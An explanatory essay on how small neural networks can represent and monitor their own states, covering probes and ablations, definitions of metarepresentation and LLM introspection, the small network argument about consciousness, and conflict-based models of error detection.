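# Whether small neural networks can represent and monitor their own activity

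## What representing and monitoring one's own activity means

An artificial neural network monitors itself when it takes its own internal states as input and produces a signal about them that it can use. People regularly do something similar. A typist notices a slip before looking at the screen, and a student can often tell a guess from a memory. To find out what a network needs to do anything comparable, researchers have built small ones, some with a handful of parts and some with a few hundred thousand adjustable numbers. They are partly interested in how people monitor themselves, which many of these networks are built to model. Researchers have since asked the same question about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce fluent sentences about their own thoughts whether or not anything inside them corresponds to those sentences.

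### Units, weights and training

The basic part of a network is the unit. It takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Using this function, a unit with weights 2 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.1, given the inputs 0.5 and 1, outputs 1 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A unit's output is called its activation, and the network's activity is the set of all its units' activations.

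A neural network's units are arranged in layers. For example, a small classifier might sort 8-by-8-pixel pictures of handwritten digits into 3s and 8s. The 64 pixel values go to three hidden units, called "hidden" because they are neither input nor output. These feed two output units, one per digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose unit is more active. The network has 192 weights into the hidden layer, 6 weights out of it and 5 biases, for a total of 203 numbers. Sorting the digits is its first-order task, meaning its task about the outside world.

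The 203 numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. The researcher shows the network labelled pictures and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the right answers. An algorithm then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats thousands of times. A loss that depends only on digit labels does not directly train the network to track its own activity, but a researcher can add a term that does.

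The classifier runs once, from pixels to answer. A recurrent network takes its hidden activations from one time step as inputs at the next, which lets it carry information through time. Taking its own states as input is not enough to make a network monitor itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that every layer of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, also works on hidden states, and that this alone does not make a network introspective.

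### Four claims about one classifier

Suppose that hidden unit A responds to shapes typical of a 3, and hidden unit B to shapes typical of an 8. On some pictures the two activations come out almost equal. Such a near-tie is a fact about the network's own activity, and a researcher who announces that the network "represents" it could mean any of four things:

(a) The network's state contains information about the near-tie.

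(b) A probe can read that information.

(c) The network itself uses the information.

(d) The network represents the near-tie as a fact about itself.

Claim (a) is trivially true. A near-tie is a relation between A and B, so anyone who has the activations can work it out. The same goes for every other fact about the network's activity, even if the network's weights are random. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, places this sense of representation at the least demanding of three levels used in their fields. At that level, any non-constant function of some data represents the data, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The review does not treat this usage as wrong. But a network could hardly fail to carry information about its own states in this sense, so saying that it does is not a finding.

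Testing claim (b) requires a probe, a small classifier that the researcher trains to read a given fact from a network's activations. The researcher runs a thousand pictures, records the hidden activations, labels each run as a near-tie or not, fits the probe on half of the runs and tests it on the rest. Most probes are linear, which means they weight the activations, add them up and compare the sum with a threshold. A linear probe on A and B would do badly because, on a plot of A against B, the near-ties form a band along the diagonal, with clear 3s on one side and clear 8s on the other, and no single straight line can separate the band from both sides. If the network had two more units, one computing A − B and the other B − A, each with negative values set to zero, their sum would be the size of the gap, and a linear probe on these "gap units" would succeed. The gap units would add no information,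 but they would put the existing information into what Baker and colleagues call a usable format. How usable a format is depends on what kind of reader one assumes.

A good probe score can also mislead. Suppose the third hidden unit, C, responds to smudges, and smudged pictures tend to produce near-ties. A linear probe on all three hidden units will then beat chance by using C, which carries information about the picture. One control is to train a second probe on the input alone, as Singh and colleagues do with language models. If the second probe does as well, the first probe's score is not evidence of anything specific to the hidden states.

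Even information in the right format may have no causal effect. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), a paper on small simulated creatures with tiny networks for brains, raises this worry about correlational measures in general, because an outside observer chooses which features to correlate, and the correlation may have no causal relevance for the creature.

Claim (c) is about that causal relevance, so testing it requires an intervention. Suppose the classifier has a third output, "pass", which declines to answer, and that after training it comes on for most near-ties. The gap units may be driving this output, or the smudge unit C may be driving it without them. A researcher can find out with a lesion (called an ablation in machine learning), which removes or silences part of a network to see what it contributed. Silencing both gap units would imitate a perfect tie, so if they drive the pass output,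 the network will pass on everything, including clean digits. Holding them at their average value removes the information without imitating a tie. If the passes then stop following near-ties while clean digits still get the right answer, the network was using the gap. If nothing changes, it was not using the gap, however well the probe scored.

A lesion result still does not settle what the lesioned part represented. Baker and colleagues give the example of the frog's midbrain. Neuroscientists have known for decades that part of it responds to moving dark spots and causes the frog to snap at prey, but they still disagree about what that activity represents.

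Claim (d) concerns that gap. Even if the gap units drive the passes, they might stand for either "this picture is ambiguous" or "these two detectors conflict", and on ordinary pictures both descriptions predict the same behaviour. Only the conflict reading would make the gap units a metarepresentation, which is a representation of another representation in the same system, and not only of what that other representation stands for. Singh and colleagues insist that a state is not about another merely because the two covary. A bimetallic strip bends with the temperature, but calling the bend a representation adds little to the physical explanation. They acknowledge that they have no decisive test, but they name kinds of evidence that would help, and these apply easily enough to the classifier. The gap units should respond to conflicts with different causes, including noise that the researcher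 adds directly to A and B while the picture is clean. Other parts of the network should use the signal as information about the processing, for instance to hedge. The researcher should also be able to vary the proposed content, conflict, independently of the cue, smudging, by using smudged pictures that produce no tie and clean ones that do.

Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) use a different standard in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*. They describe a population of neurons whose average firing rate represents the length of a line, while the spread of the rates carries information about how reliable that representation is. If the brain uses the spread to set how much weight the length estimate gets, they count the spread as a metacognitive representation. By this standard, the classifier has a metacognitive representation once the lesion shows that the gap units control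 the passes, and (d) becomes nearly the same as (c). By the standard of Singh and colleagues, a subtraction circuit that works like any other feature detector gives no reason to speak of introspection. The disagreement is partly about terminology and partly about whether the signal still works for conflicts unlike those in training, which a researcher can test whatever the signal is called.

### Confidence and correctness

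Many experiments measure behaviour instead of examining the system's internal activity. The system performs the first-order task, then rates its confidence in its answer or bets on it. Type-1 performance is how well it does the task. Type-2 sensitivity is how well its confidence separates its correct answers from its errors, independent of how often it is correct.

Suppose a network gives five answers, of which three are correct, with confidence 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and two are wrong, with confidence 0.4 and 0.6. Its type-1 performance is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Its type-2 sensitivity can be measured by the type-2 AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Here there are six ways to pair a correct answer with an error, and the correct answer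 has the higher confidence in all of them except the pair with 0.5 for the correct answer and 0.6 for the error. The type-2 AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve gives a second route to the same figure. As Stephen Fleming and Hakwan Lau explain in *How to measure metacognition*, one picks a cut-off for "high" confidence and computes two rates. The type-2 hit rate is the share of correct answers that have high confidence, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of errors that have it. Moving the cut-off down through the five answers gives:

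| "High" confidence means at least | Type-2 hit rate | Type-2 false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate has height 2/3 over the left half of the graph and height 1 over the right half, so the area under it is 1/3 + 1/2, which is again 5/6.

The type-2 AUROC does not depend on whether a system tends towards high or low confidence. *Measuring metacognitive performance* describes this as an advantage over simple correlations between confidence and accuracy. Subtracting 0.3 from every rating in the example leaves the order within all six pairs unchanged. However, the measure tends to change with type-1 performance. If the researcher replaces smudged pictures with clean ones, accuracy and the type-2 AUROC usually both rise, even though the network arrives at its confidence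 in the same way. The scores of two networks are therefore hard to compare unless both do about equally well on the first-order task.

A high score is also weak evidence for claim (d). If the classifier's "confidence" is just the activation of its winning output, it will be large for clean digits and small for smudged ones. It will therefore probably separate correct answers from errors quite well, even though no part of the network evaluates any other part. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, made the general point that a confidence judgement in people and animals is behaviour about behaviour, and that it may rest on information about the stimulus (first-order confidence) or on a representation of the decision itself (second-order confidence).

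### What counts as introspection

With language models, monitoring can also involve a report in words. Introspection, in the sense most of the dispute is about, is an accurate report of an internal state that the state itself causes through an internal route, rather than one the system infers from its own outputs. Jack Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sets out four criteria for this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

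Lindsey requires a model's description of its own state to be accurate, which rules out a model that claims knowledge it lacks. The description must also be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. A model that describes itself as a transformer is right, but it may only be repeating a phrase from training. The third criterion, internality, excludes descriptions that the model infers from its own output. A model with an artificial obsession could detect it by reading back its last few sentences, as any reader could. Last, Lindsey requires a metacognitive representation, which he motivates with a thought experiment in which a researcher stimulates units that push a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", a natural way to start any answer, and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The report is correct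 and the state caused it, but nothing in the model registered the state before the word came out.

This last criterion adds a report to claim (d), and Lindsey grants that he does not demonstrate it directly. His evidence comes from concept injection, which adds a known activation pattern to a model while it runs. He then asks the model whether it notices. The injected word cannot by itself supply the answer to this yes-or-no question. Singh and colleagues reply that a crude rule could supply it by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold.

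Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a weaker definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. A model that reads its own tame prose and concludes that its temperature is low meets this definition, although the causal chain runs through text it has already produced. Siyuan Song and colleagues object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that this is not the kind of introspection that matters, because another model could read the same prose and draw the same conclusion.

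Some researchers also require privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that others do not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger: a person knows they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it from signs. For machines, researchers define privileged access by comparison. Belinda Li, in *Introspective Interpretability*, credits a model with it if the model explains itself better than a second model that has equal resources and can see the first model's inputs and outputs. According to Singh and colleagues, Song and colleagues require an advantage over any process that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less.

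Privileged access is always relative to some outsider. Someone who has all 203 numbers of the digit classifier and its activations has everything the classifier has, so the classifier has no privileged access relative to that person. According to Singh and colleagues, privileged access is also not enough for introspection in the sense of claim (d). For example, a model could run through its answer internally and read off the first letter. An outsider could not get that letter from the prompt, but no state in the model would be about another state.

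Another family of definitions concerns what a model would do rather than its internal states. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model's policy π(a|s), the probability that it produces the next word a after the text s. For a property f, a model is "f-introspective" if it can compute f(π(a|s), s) directly and with high accuracy. If f is "the second word of the answer", the model must name that word without first writing the answer out. The paper uses "mechanistic introspection" for a wider class that includes predicting internal activations, where f also takes the network's parameters as input. A model could have policy introspection without knowing about its internal activity, just as a driver can know that she will brake at an amber light without knowing what happens in her head when she does. Success on a policy test therefore barely changes the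 case for claim (d).

### Why small networks

Claims (c) and (d) are hard to test in brains. Baker and colleagues note that switching nerve tissue on or off often affects whole regions rather than specific circuits, and that researchers observe the brain only imperfectly. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every activation and remove any part. Singh and colleagues stress that this is also true of large language models, but nobody can test every combination of parts in a model that large. The digit classifier with its gap units has only five internal units, so there are 32 combinations to silence, including none, and an ordinary laptop can try each one on every test picture. It can also retrain the network from a hundred random starting points to check whether the first result was due to chance.

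Another advantage of small networks comes from their training data rather than their size. Language models learn from text full of people describing their inner lives, and Lindsey warns that this lets them act like introspective agents whether or not they are. The digit classifier has seen only digits, so if it contains a signal about its own near-ties, imitation of human talk can't explain it. But nobody can ask the classifier anything, so the evidence for (d) has to come from its wiring, its responses and the effects of removing parts of it.

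## Arguments from networks of a few units

A network small enough to wire by hand needs no training, and a reader can work out all of its behavior on paper. In this example, A and B are a digit classifier's two answer units, A for "3" and B for "8", and a third unit, F, flags near-ties. F multiplies A by 1 and B by −1, so its sum is A − B. It outputs 1 if that sum is between −0.2 and 0.2, and 0 otherwise. When A is 0.55 and B is 0.45, the difference is 0.1, so F outputs 1. When A is 0.9 and B is 0.1, the difference is 0.8, so F outputs 0.

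F needs this unusual function because clear answers lie on both sides of a near-tie. Three ordinary units can do the same job. Two are gap units, as before, and the third subtracts their total from 0.2, so it is active only for near-ties.

### What the flag represents

The network met claim (a), that its state contains the information, before anyone added F. Claim (b) is now easy to meet as well, because a probe can read F. Claim (c) is not yet true, because nothing receives F's output, and a researcher could delete F without changing any answer. The network would use the information if F drove a switch that withholds the answer. It would then give no answer for (0.55, 0.45), but would answer "3" if the researcher held F at 0.

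Claim (d), that the network represents the near-tie as a fact about itself, is harder to settle. F does well on the kinds of evidence Singh and colleagues ask for. If the researcher shows a clean 3 that produces (0.9, 0.1), then subtracts 0.35 from A and adds 0.35 to B, F fires even though the picture is unambiguous. A smudged picture that produces no tie leaves F at 0. So F tracks the conflict between the two units, not the smudging, and the switch uses F to hedge. But F is just a subtraction and a cut-off, hardly more complicated than the bimetallic strip in Singh and colleagues' warning. No facts about this network are missing, so disagreement over (d) must be about how strictly to define "metarepresentation", whereas with a trained network one might attribute it to missing facts.

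Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025) point out in *Meta-representations as representations of processes* that requiring only a representation of a representation demands very little of a network. Suppose one network turns an input x into y = f(x), and a second turns y into z = g(y). Then z represents y, but z is also just g(f(x)), another representation of the input. By this standard, every layer of every network would qualify. They also doubt that confidence is enough, because standard classifiers already turn their outputs into probabilities with a simple formula.

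*Learning to be conscious* (Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, 2019) sets a stricter standard, illustrated with three neurons. If one neuron responds to the activity of another, the first indicates the second, but it takes a third neuron to represent the fact that the first stands for the second. F doesn't meet this standard, because it compares two rival answers and carries no information about what either stands for. A unit that compared answer unit A with the picture, and fired when A was tracking 3-like shapes, would come closer. It would need a few more connections, but the network would still be tiny.

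### The small network argument

Tiny networks like this cause trouble for theories of consciousness, meaning subjective experience. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, set out the problem, which runs as follows:

1. A theorist proposes that some property of a network is sufficient for consciousness.
2. A network of very few neurons has this property.
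3. That network is not conscious.
4. So the property is not sufficient, and the theory is incomplete.

They support the second premise with examples:

| Property proposed as the basis of consciousness | Small network that has it |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Two neurons, each connected to the other |
| Synchronous firing | Three interconnected neurons that fire together |
| A winner-take-all competition that settles into a stable state | Seven neurons: three competitors, three inputs and one control neuron |
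| A loop of perception and action | A thermostat, modelled as a sensor neuron and a neuron for the heater switch |
| Complexity | Nine neurons in three weakly linked clusters |

The nine-neuron network is constructed to score well on Tononi and Edelman's complexity measure, which favours a cluster of neurons that has only loose connections to the rest and a rich repertoire of internal states. The links between clusters can be as weak as one likes. To provide the repertoire, Herzog and colleagues let each neuron's state consist of p bits, which allows 2^p states. The three neurons in a cluster agree on the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in another 50, and so on, halving the time at each step. The total is 200 × (1 − 1/2^p) milliseconds, which stays below 200 however large p is. One could object that this hides the richness inside the neurons, since each of the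 nine can be in an enormous number of states.

The obvious response is to add another condition, and they consider several. Size alone is not enough, since a row of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, gives no more reason to expect consciousness than a row of three. Requiring attention does not exclude small networks, because attention can be added as one extra input from a second small group of cells. Requiring cognition does not help either, since a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people do. They accept that recurrence, attention and complexity are necessary for consciousness, but think theorists still have to add something. They extend the argument to theories based on metarepresentation in a single sentence, without giving an example network. The three-unit flag could serve as one, at least for a theory that defines metarepresentation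 loosely.

The third premise is the weakest, because nobody knows how to measure whether two connected neurons are conscious. Herzog and colleagues rely on the reader's unwillingness to call two neurons conscious, which is a reasonable place to start but not the same kind of evidence as the wiring.

### From an argument to a test for theories

Thirteen years later, *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) made the argument one of four criteria for judging such theories and applied all four to thirteen theories. A theorist whose account covers a network of fewer than ten neurons must either deny that the network is conscious and say what the account has left out, or accept that it is conscious. In the first case, the added ingredient may explain more than the original mechanism does. The second leads towards panpsychism, the view that most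 or all systems are conscious to some degree.

A theorist who accepts that a few neurons can be conscious will struggle to find evidence for it. Researchers study consciousness in people by comparing conditions in which it is present and absent. In visual masking, for example, a second image can stop someone from seeing the first, although the first still affects their responses. Researchers cannot make such a comparison for two neurons, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that any line between conscious and unconscious small systems would be arbitrary. In their "large network argument", they add that if fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems, and the theorist must explain why a person seems to have only one consciousness.

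Tononi and Koch (2015) accept that consciousness can occur in some very simple systems. They defend integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a property of a system's causal structure and rules it out in feed-forward networks, however complex. The three-unit network is feed-forward, since its signals run only from A and B to F and then to the switch, so on this theory it has no consciousness, however well the flag works. If F also fed back into A and B, the network would have a little consciousness, whether or not the feedback improved the monitoring. Anyone who accepts this theory therefore has to treat self-monitoring and consciousness as separate questions.

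Defenders of higher-order theories cannot easily separate self-representation from consciousness, because they hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. Doerig and colleagues argue that these theories face a dilemma over what counts as a higher-order representation. If any two-stage computation counts, the theories imply that simple programs are conscious. If only something like human thought counts, the theories do not specify which other systems have an equivalent.

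Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, reply that tiny networks do not have the property in question. On the version of higher-order theory that requires a higher-order thought, the system must be able to represent concepts, and they doubt that a few nodes can do this. On their own version, perceptual reality monitoring, a mechanism must distinguish activity triggered by the outside world from activity the brain generated itself, and meaningful signals from noise. Most importantly, it must send the result to a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions.

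The flag clearly fails this last requirement, since its switch can only withhold an answer. But the reply relies heavily on general reasoning, the kind of added ingredient that worried Doerig and colleagues. A small network could presumably do a crude version of the first two tasks. Michel and Lau raise a similar point against rival theories, asking whether fairly simple artificial networks could perform the functions those theories propose to some degree.

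### What the thermostat lacks

Another reply sets a richer requirement, which Cleeremans (2011) develops using the example of a thermostat. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that a thermostat might have very simple experiences because it can switch between two states. Cleeremans agrees that a thermostat is sensitive to temperature, but argues that it is not aware of temperature because it does not know that it is sensitive to it and does not care whether the room is hot or cold.

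He says that a talking thermostat that constantly announced the temperature and its own decisions would not be conscious either, because the announcements are an extra process added to the switch. The case for consciousness would be somewhat stronger if the thermostat learned to prefer certain temperatures.

To explain what "knowing" would add, Cleeremans uses a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained in 1986 on two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Maria" and "wife", the network had to produce the name of the relative. Each name had its own input unit, so nothing in the inputs marked anyone as Italian, but after training some hidden units responded to nationality. Cleeremans calls this knowledge in the network but not for the network, because it helps to produce the answer but the network cannot do anything else with it.

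His proposed remedy is an observer outside the chain of processing that produces the answer, because every layer inside that chain already redescribes the one before it. In its general form, the observer is a second network that takes the entire first network as input, and his group has trained such pairs. F is a miniature version that reads A and B without helping to choose between them. F has no effect on anything unless it controls the switch, and then it is no longer a pure observer. Cleeremans and colleagues leave open how independent the observer has to be.

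F still lacks the other things that Cleeremans and colleagues say awareness depends on: massive processing resources that can simulate some of the system's own workings, continuous learning, and a rich social environment from which the system can build models of itself. These conditions exclude every network in the table, and they are more specific than a demand for many neurons. However, Cleeremans and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough, so we cannot use them to determine where between nine neurons and a human being consciousness begins.

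### Self-monitoring without the question of consciousness

Most of this dispute disappears if the question is only whether a network monitors itself. The small network argument depends on its third premise, that the tiny network lacks the property in question, and there is no reason to accept that premise for self-monitoring. With its switch connected, the three-unit network takes its own states as input and produces a signal that it uses. The example used against a theory of consciousness therefore shows that a network can monitor itself with only three units.

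If a subtraction and a cut-off are enough for self-monitoring, training could easily produce something similar in a larger network wherever this lowers the loss, so finding it there would not be very surprising. Size by itself is also weak evidence of self-monitoring, because the row of ten billion neurons may lack what the three-unit network has, a unit that compares two others.

The useful question is how much a network monitors and how well. F monitors two activations, A and B, but not the hidden layer. Its yes-or-no signal shows whether A and B conflict, not whether the answer is wrong. If a badly written 3 produces (0.1, 0.9), the network outputs "8", and F stays at 0 because the gap is wide. Detecting this mistake would require information that A and B do not contain.

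### Why a self-model has to leave things out

A network could monitor far more of its activity than F does, but it cannot contain a separate copy of each of its units. For example, a classifier with three hidden units and two output units could be given five copy units, each repeating the activation of one original unit. The network would then have ten units, and the five new ones would have no copies. Five more units could copy those, but they would have no copies either. In general, if a network has N units and at least one of them is not a copy, it has at most N − 1 copy units. If each of these repeats one unit, at least one unit has no copy.

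This counting argument rules out less than it might seem to, because it assumes that each copy unit holds only one activation and treats the copies as further things to copy. If the five copy units always match the five originals, anyone who knows this can work out all ten activations from the copies alone. So part of a network can determine the state of the whole, but the network can't have an explicit entry for every unit, including the units that hold the entries.

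The problem grows if the network must also represent its weights. The digit classifier has 203 weights and biases. Storing each in its own unit would take 203 new units, each with at least one weight and a bias, which adds at least 406 numbers to store.

A complete copy would not be very useful, because exact duplicates of A and B would leave the near-tie as hard for a linear probe to read as before. F is more useful for deciding when to pass because it discards most of the information. It gives the same output for (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), so it cannot show which digit is ahead, but the switch does not need that information. A self-model with a different purpose, such as naming the runner-up, would have to preserve which digit is ahead.

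Kanai and colleagues measured how much of a network's description survives severe compression, although they compressed descriptions of other networks, not a network's description of itself. They trained hundreds of small networks on each of 41 sets of images or sounds. Each network had 4,096 weights, 256 for each of 16 hidden units. A separate network compressed each unit's 256 weights into 3 numbers, and another compressed the resulting 48 numbers into 16.

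A simple classifier that looks for the most similar known networks used those 16 numbers to tell whether a network had learned from images or sounds, and was right in all 4,100 test cases. It named the exact dataset, out of 20, in only 25.4% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing within the right modality, so the compression had lost most of the detail. The same classifier did worse when given all 4,096 weights. It labelled every network as visual, which was right about half the time, and named the correct dataset in 7.85% of cases. This may be partly because it compares weights position by position, although the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. A better classifier might have extracted more information from the full set.

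The compressing networks had direct access to the weights they described. Brain regions do not have this access to each other's weights, but Kanai and colleagues suggest that one region could learn what another does by observing the other's inputs and outputs together.

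## Error signals that need no separate monitor

The near-tie flag in the three-unit network misses confident mistakes, such as a badly written 3 that the network classifies as an 8 by a wide margin. A recurrent network can catch such mistakes because it can keep processing the picture after it has answered. If the activation for "3" then rises while "8" is still active, the conflict suggests that the answer was wrong. Psychologists have used a network of about a dozen units to show how this process could explain the way people catch their own slips.

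### Why a hasty error activates the correct response

People who press the wrong key under time pressure usually notice. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) describes an experiment by the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt in which young adults reported 79% of their errors, taking about 700 milliseconds to do so. Correcting an error by pressing the right key took only about 250 milliseconds. Electrodes on the scalp pick up an even earlier response, a negative voltage called the error-related negativity, which begins around the time of the wrong keypress and peaks roughly 100 milliseconds later. Yeung and colleagues argue that the brain doesn't need to compare the response a person made with the one they should have made, although many researchers took the error-related negativity to be the output of such a comparison.

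Their network performs the flanker task. A person sees three letters and presses the left key if the middle one is H, or the right key if it is S, ignoring the letters on either side (the flankers). SHS is harder than HHH because its flankers correspond to the wrong key. The network has six letter units (an H unit and an S unit for each position), three attention units (one for each position) and two response units (left and right). Connections between layers are excitatory, and units within a layer inhibit each other. Every unit receives random noise at every time step, and the network responds as soon as one response unit passes a threshold, normally 0.18.

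Suppose the letters are SHS. The flankers partly activate the right-hand unit, noise pushes it over the threshold, and the network presses the wrong key before it has properly processed the middle letter. Input from the letters continues, and the unit for the middle H gradually outcompetes the other letter units and drives the left-hand response unit while the right-hand unit is still active from the error. At the standard settings, the correct unit later passes the threshold after 63% of errors, so the network often corrects itself without detecting the error.

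After a correct keypress, further processing strengthens the chosen response and suppresses the competing one. If both responses are active well after a keypress, that is therefore a fairly specific sign of an error.

### Conflict as a product

The simplest measure of conflict between two mutually inhibiting responses is the product of their activations. Activations of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, while 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.36, four times as much, although the total activation has risen only from 1.0 to 1.2. A unit with negative activation sends nothing to other units, so a fully suppressed response produces no conflict. The near-tie flag would come on for activations of 0.1 and 0.1, but their product is only 0.01 because neither response is very active.

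The general formula is conflict = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼwᵢⱼ, where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j. In the flanker network, the two response units inhibit each other with a weight of −3, and the sum counts the pair twice, so conflict is six times the product of their activations. The two examples become 0.54 and 2.16, and their ratio stays the same.

In 2001, Botvinick and colleagues had already added a unit that computes this number and, in their version, also adjusts attention on later trials. So one part of the network reads the network's states, in the same limited sense as the flag does, but no part holds the correct answer or compares it with the answer the network gave.

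### What the model reproduced

Yeung and colleagues treated each time step as 16 milliseconds and subtracted the conflict on correct trials from the conflict on error trials. The difference appeared around the time of the response and peaked 80 milliseconds later, close to the timing of the human brain signal.

The model also reproduced a finding that had seemed to contradict it. People's error signal is larger after errors on displays like HHH than on displays like SHS, although SHS is the display with conflicting letters. In the network, all three letters of HHH support the correct response after the error, so the unit for that response becomes more active than it does with SHS and conflicts more strongly with the unit for the wrong response.

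Another finding had suggested that the brain predicts its own errors. Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, made one letter the target on 80% of trials. When the flankers conflicted with the target, people were wrong nearly 70% of the time on the rare target and less than 5% of the time on the common one. Their error signal was small for the rare target and large for the common one. Holroyd and Coles proposed that dopamine neurons signal to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the frontal lobes, when events are worse than expected, so an error that a person half expects produces a smaller signal.

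Yeung and colleagues obtained the same ordering from a network that makes no predictions. They made the units for the common letter and its response more excitable, by factors of 1.5 and 1.2, chosen to match people's error rates. As a result, the correct response builds up weakly after an error on a rare target, so there is little conflict. An error signal can therefore vary with how surprising the error is without the network representing how likely the error was.

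They also tested conflict as an error detector by signalling an error whenever the total conflict after the response exceeded a threshold. With settings that favoured accuracy, the network made 90 errors in 1,000 trials, and one threshold caught 75% of them while giving false alarms on only 4.5% of correct trials. But with 910 correct trials, that rate produced 41 false alarms against 68 errors caught, so only 62% of the signals marked real errors.

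The false alarms came from conflict that had not yet died down when the network responded. Waiting before adding up the conflict solved most of the problem. At the standard settings, a detector that waited six steps, or 96 milliseconds, caught 92% of errors, and over 80% of its signals were correct. With the accuracy settings, the best detector caught 95% of errors, and fewer than 3% of its signals were false alarms. Rabbitt's participants caught 80–95% of their errors, and 7–9% of their signals were false. The comparison is loose because the participants made fewer errors than the network, but it shows that a running total and a threshold can detect errors.

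### A rival with a critic

*A Mechanism for Error Detection in Speeded Response Time Tasks* (Holroyd, Yeung and colleagues, 2005) turned the learning account into a working error detector, with co-authors from both camps. The system has a task network and a separate module, the critic, which has a unit for each pairing of a letter with a response. The unit for S and the left key, the wrong response, has a negative value. It turns on when the task network has identified an S and pressed left. This lowers the critic's estimate of how things are going, and the drop is the error signal. If the estimate drops from 0.5 to −0.5, for example, the signal is −1. The signal then makes the task network respond more slowly on the following trials.

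The critic can detect an error even if the letter and response units are active at different times, because it stores the letter until the trial ends. It can also account for the brain's response to feedback. When people try to press a button after exactly one second and then learn that they were off, a similar brain wave follows, although no two responses are competing at that moment. The conflict model does not explain this wave, but it does explain brain activity during difficult trials that end in a correct response, which the critic does not. The two mechanisms are less different than they look, because conflict calculated across the letter and response units together would closely resemble the critic's values, as Holroyd and colleagues point out.

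The review *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* (2023) reports that later evidence on the conflict model is mixed. Another review, *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* (2022), calls the model attractive because it requires no structure that "knows" an error is occurring. But people also show a small negative wave after some correct responses, where the model produces almost no conflict.

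Time pressure is another difficulty because results differ on how it affects the error signal. Yeung and colleagues simulated an emphasis on accuracy by raising the response threshold and strengthening attention, and the simulated error signal grew, as it had in earlier experiments. *Error awareness as evidence accumulation* (2012) found no clear effect of time pressure in people. It also cites simulations by Steinhauser and colleagues that showed the opposite effect, with lower time pressure reducing the conflict after errors. The prediction seems to depend on how a modeller represents an emphasis on accuracy in the network's settings.

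*Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips* (Pfister, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) measured when 30 participants released a key as well as when they pressed it. They held wrong keys for 120 milliseconds on average and correct keys for 142. The brain signal had one component tied to the press and another tied to the release, and both differed between errors and correct responses. The researchers also used a version of the conflict network to simulate 34 datasets of 1,248 trials each. The network predicts shorter presses for errors because the correct response unit inhibits the wrong one, so brief presses alone would not show that the brain actively cancels errors. The simulations reproduced the component at the press but produced nothing systematic at the release, so the release component is harder to explain with this model.

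### Confidence from output probabilities

A feed-forward classifier's output scores give some indication of how likely its answer is to be wrong, even though the network cannot reconsider that answer. Most classifiers convert these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If the digit classifier's scores are 2 for "3" and 0 for "8", the probability of "3" is e²/(e² + e⁰), or about 0.88. If the scores are 1 and 0.8, it is about 0.55. The higher probability can serve as the network's confidence without additional units.

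*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, tested how well a network's highest class probability for each test example separated correct answers from errors, and familiar inputs from inputs unlike the training data. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the method proved useful for images, language and speech and was still not easy to beat.

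Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned against taking the probability literally, because the average probability that classifiers gave to their wrong answers was misleading. Probabilities can separate correct answers from errors well and still be misleading. If a classifier gave all its correct answers 0.99 and all its errors 0.9, its type-2 AUROC would be a perfect 1, but every answer given 0.9 would be wrong, when a probability of 0.9 should mean that nine in ten are right.

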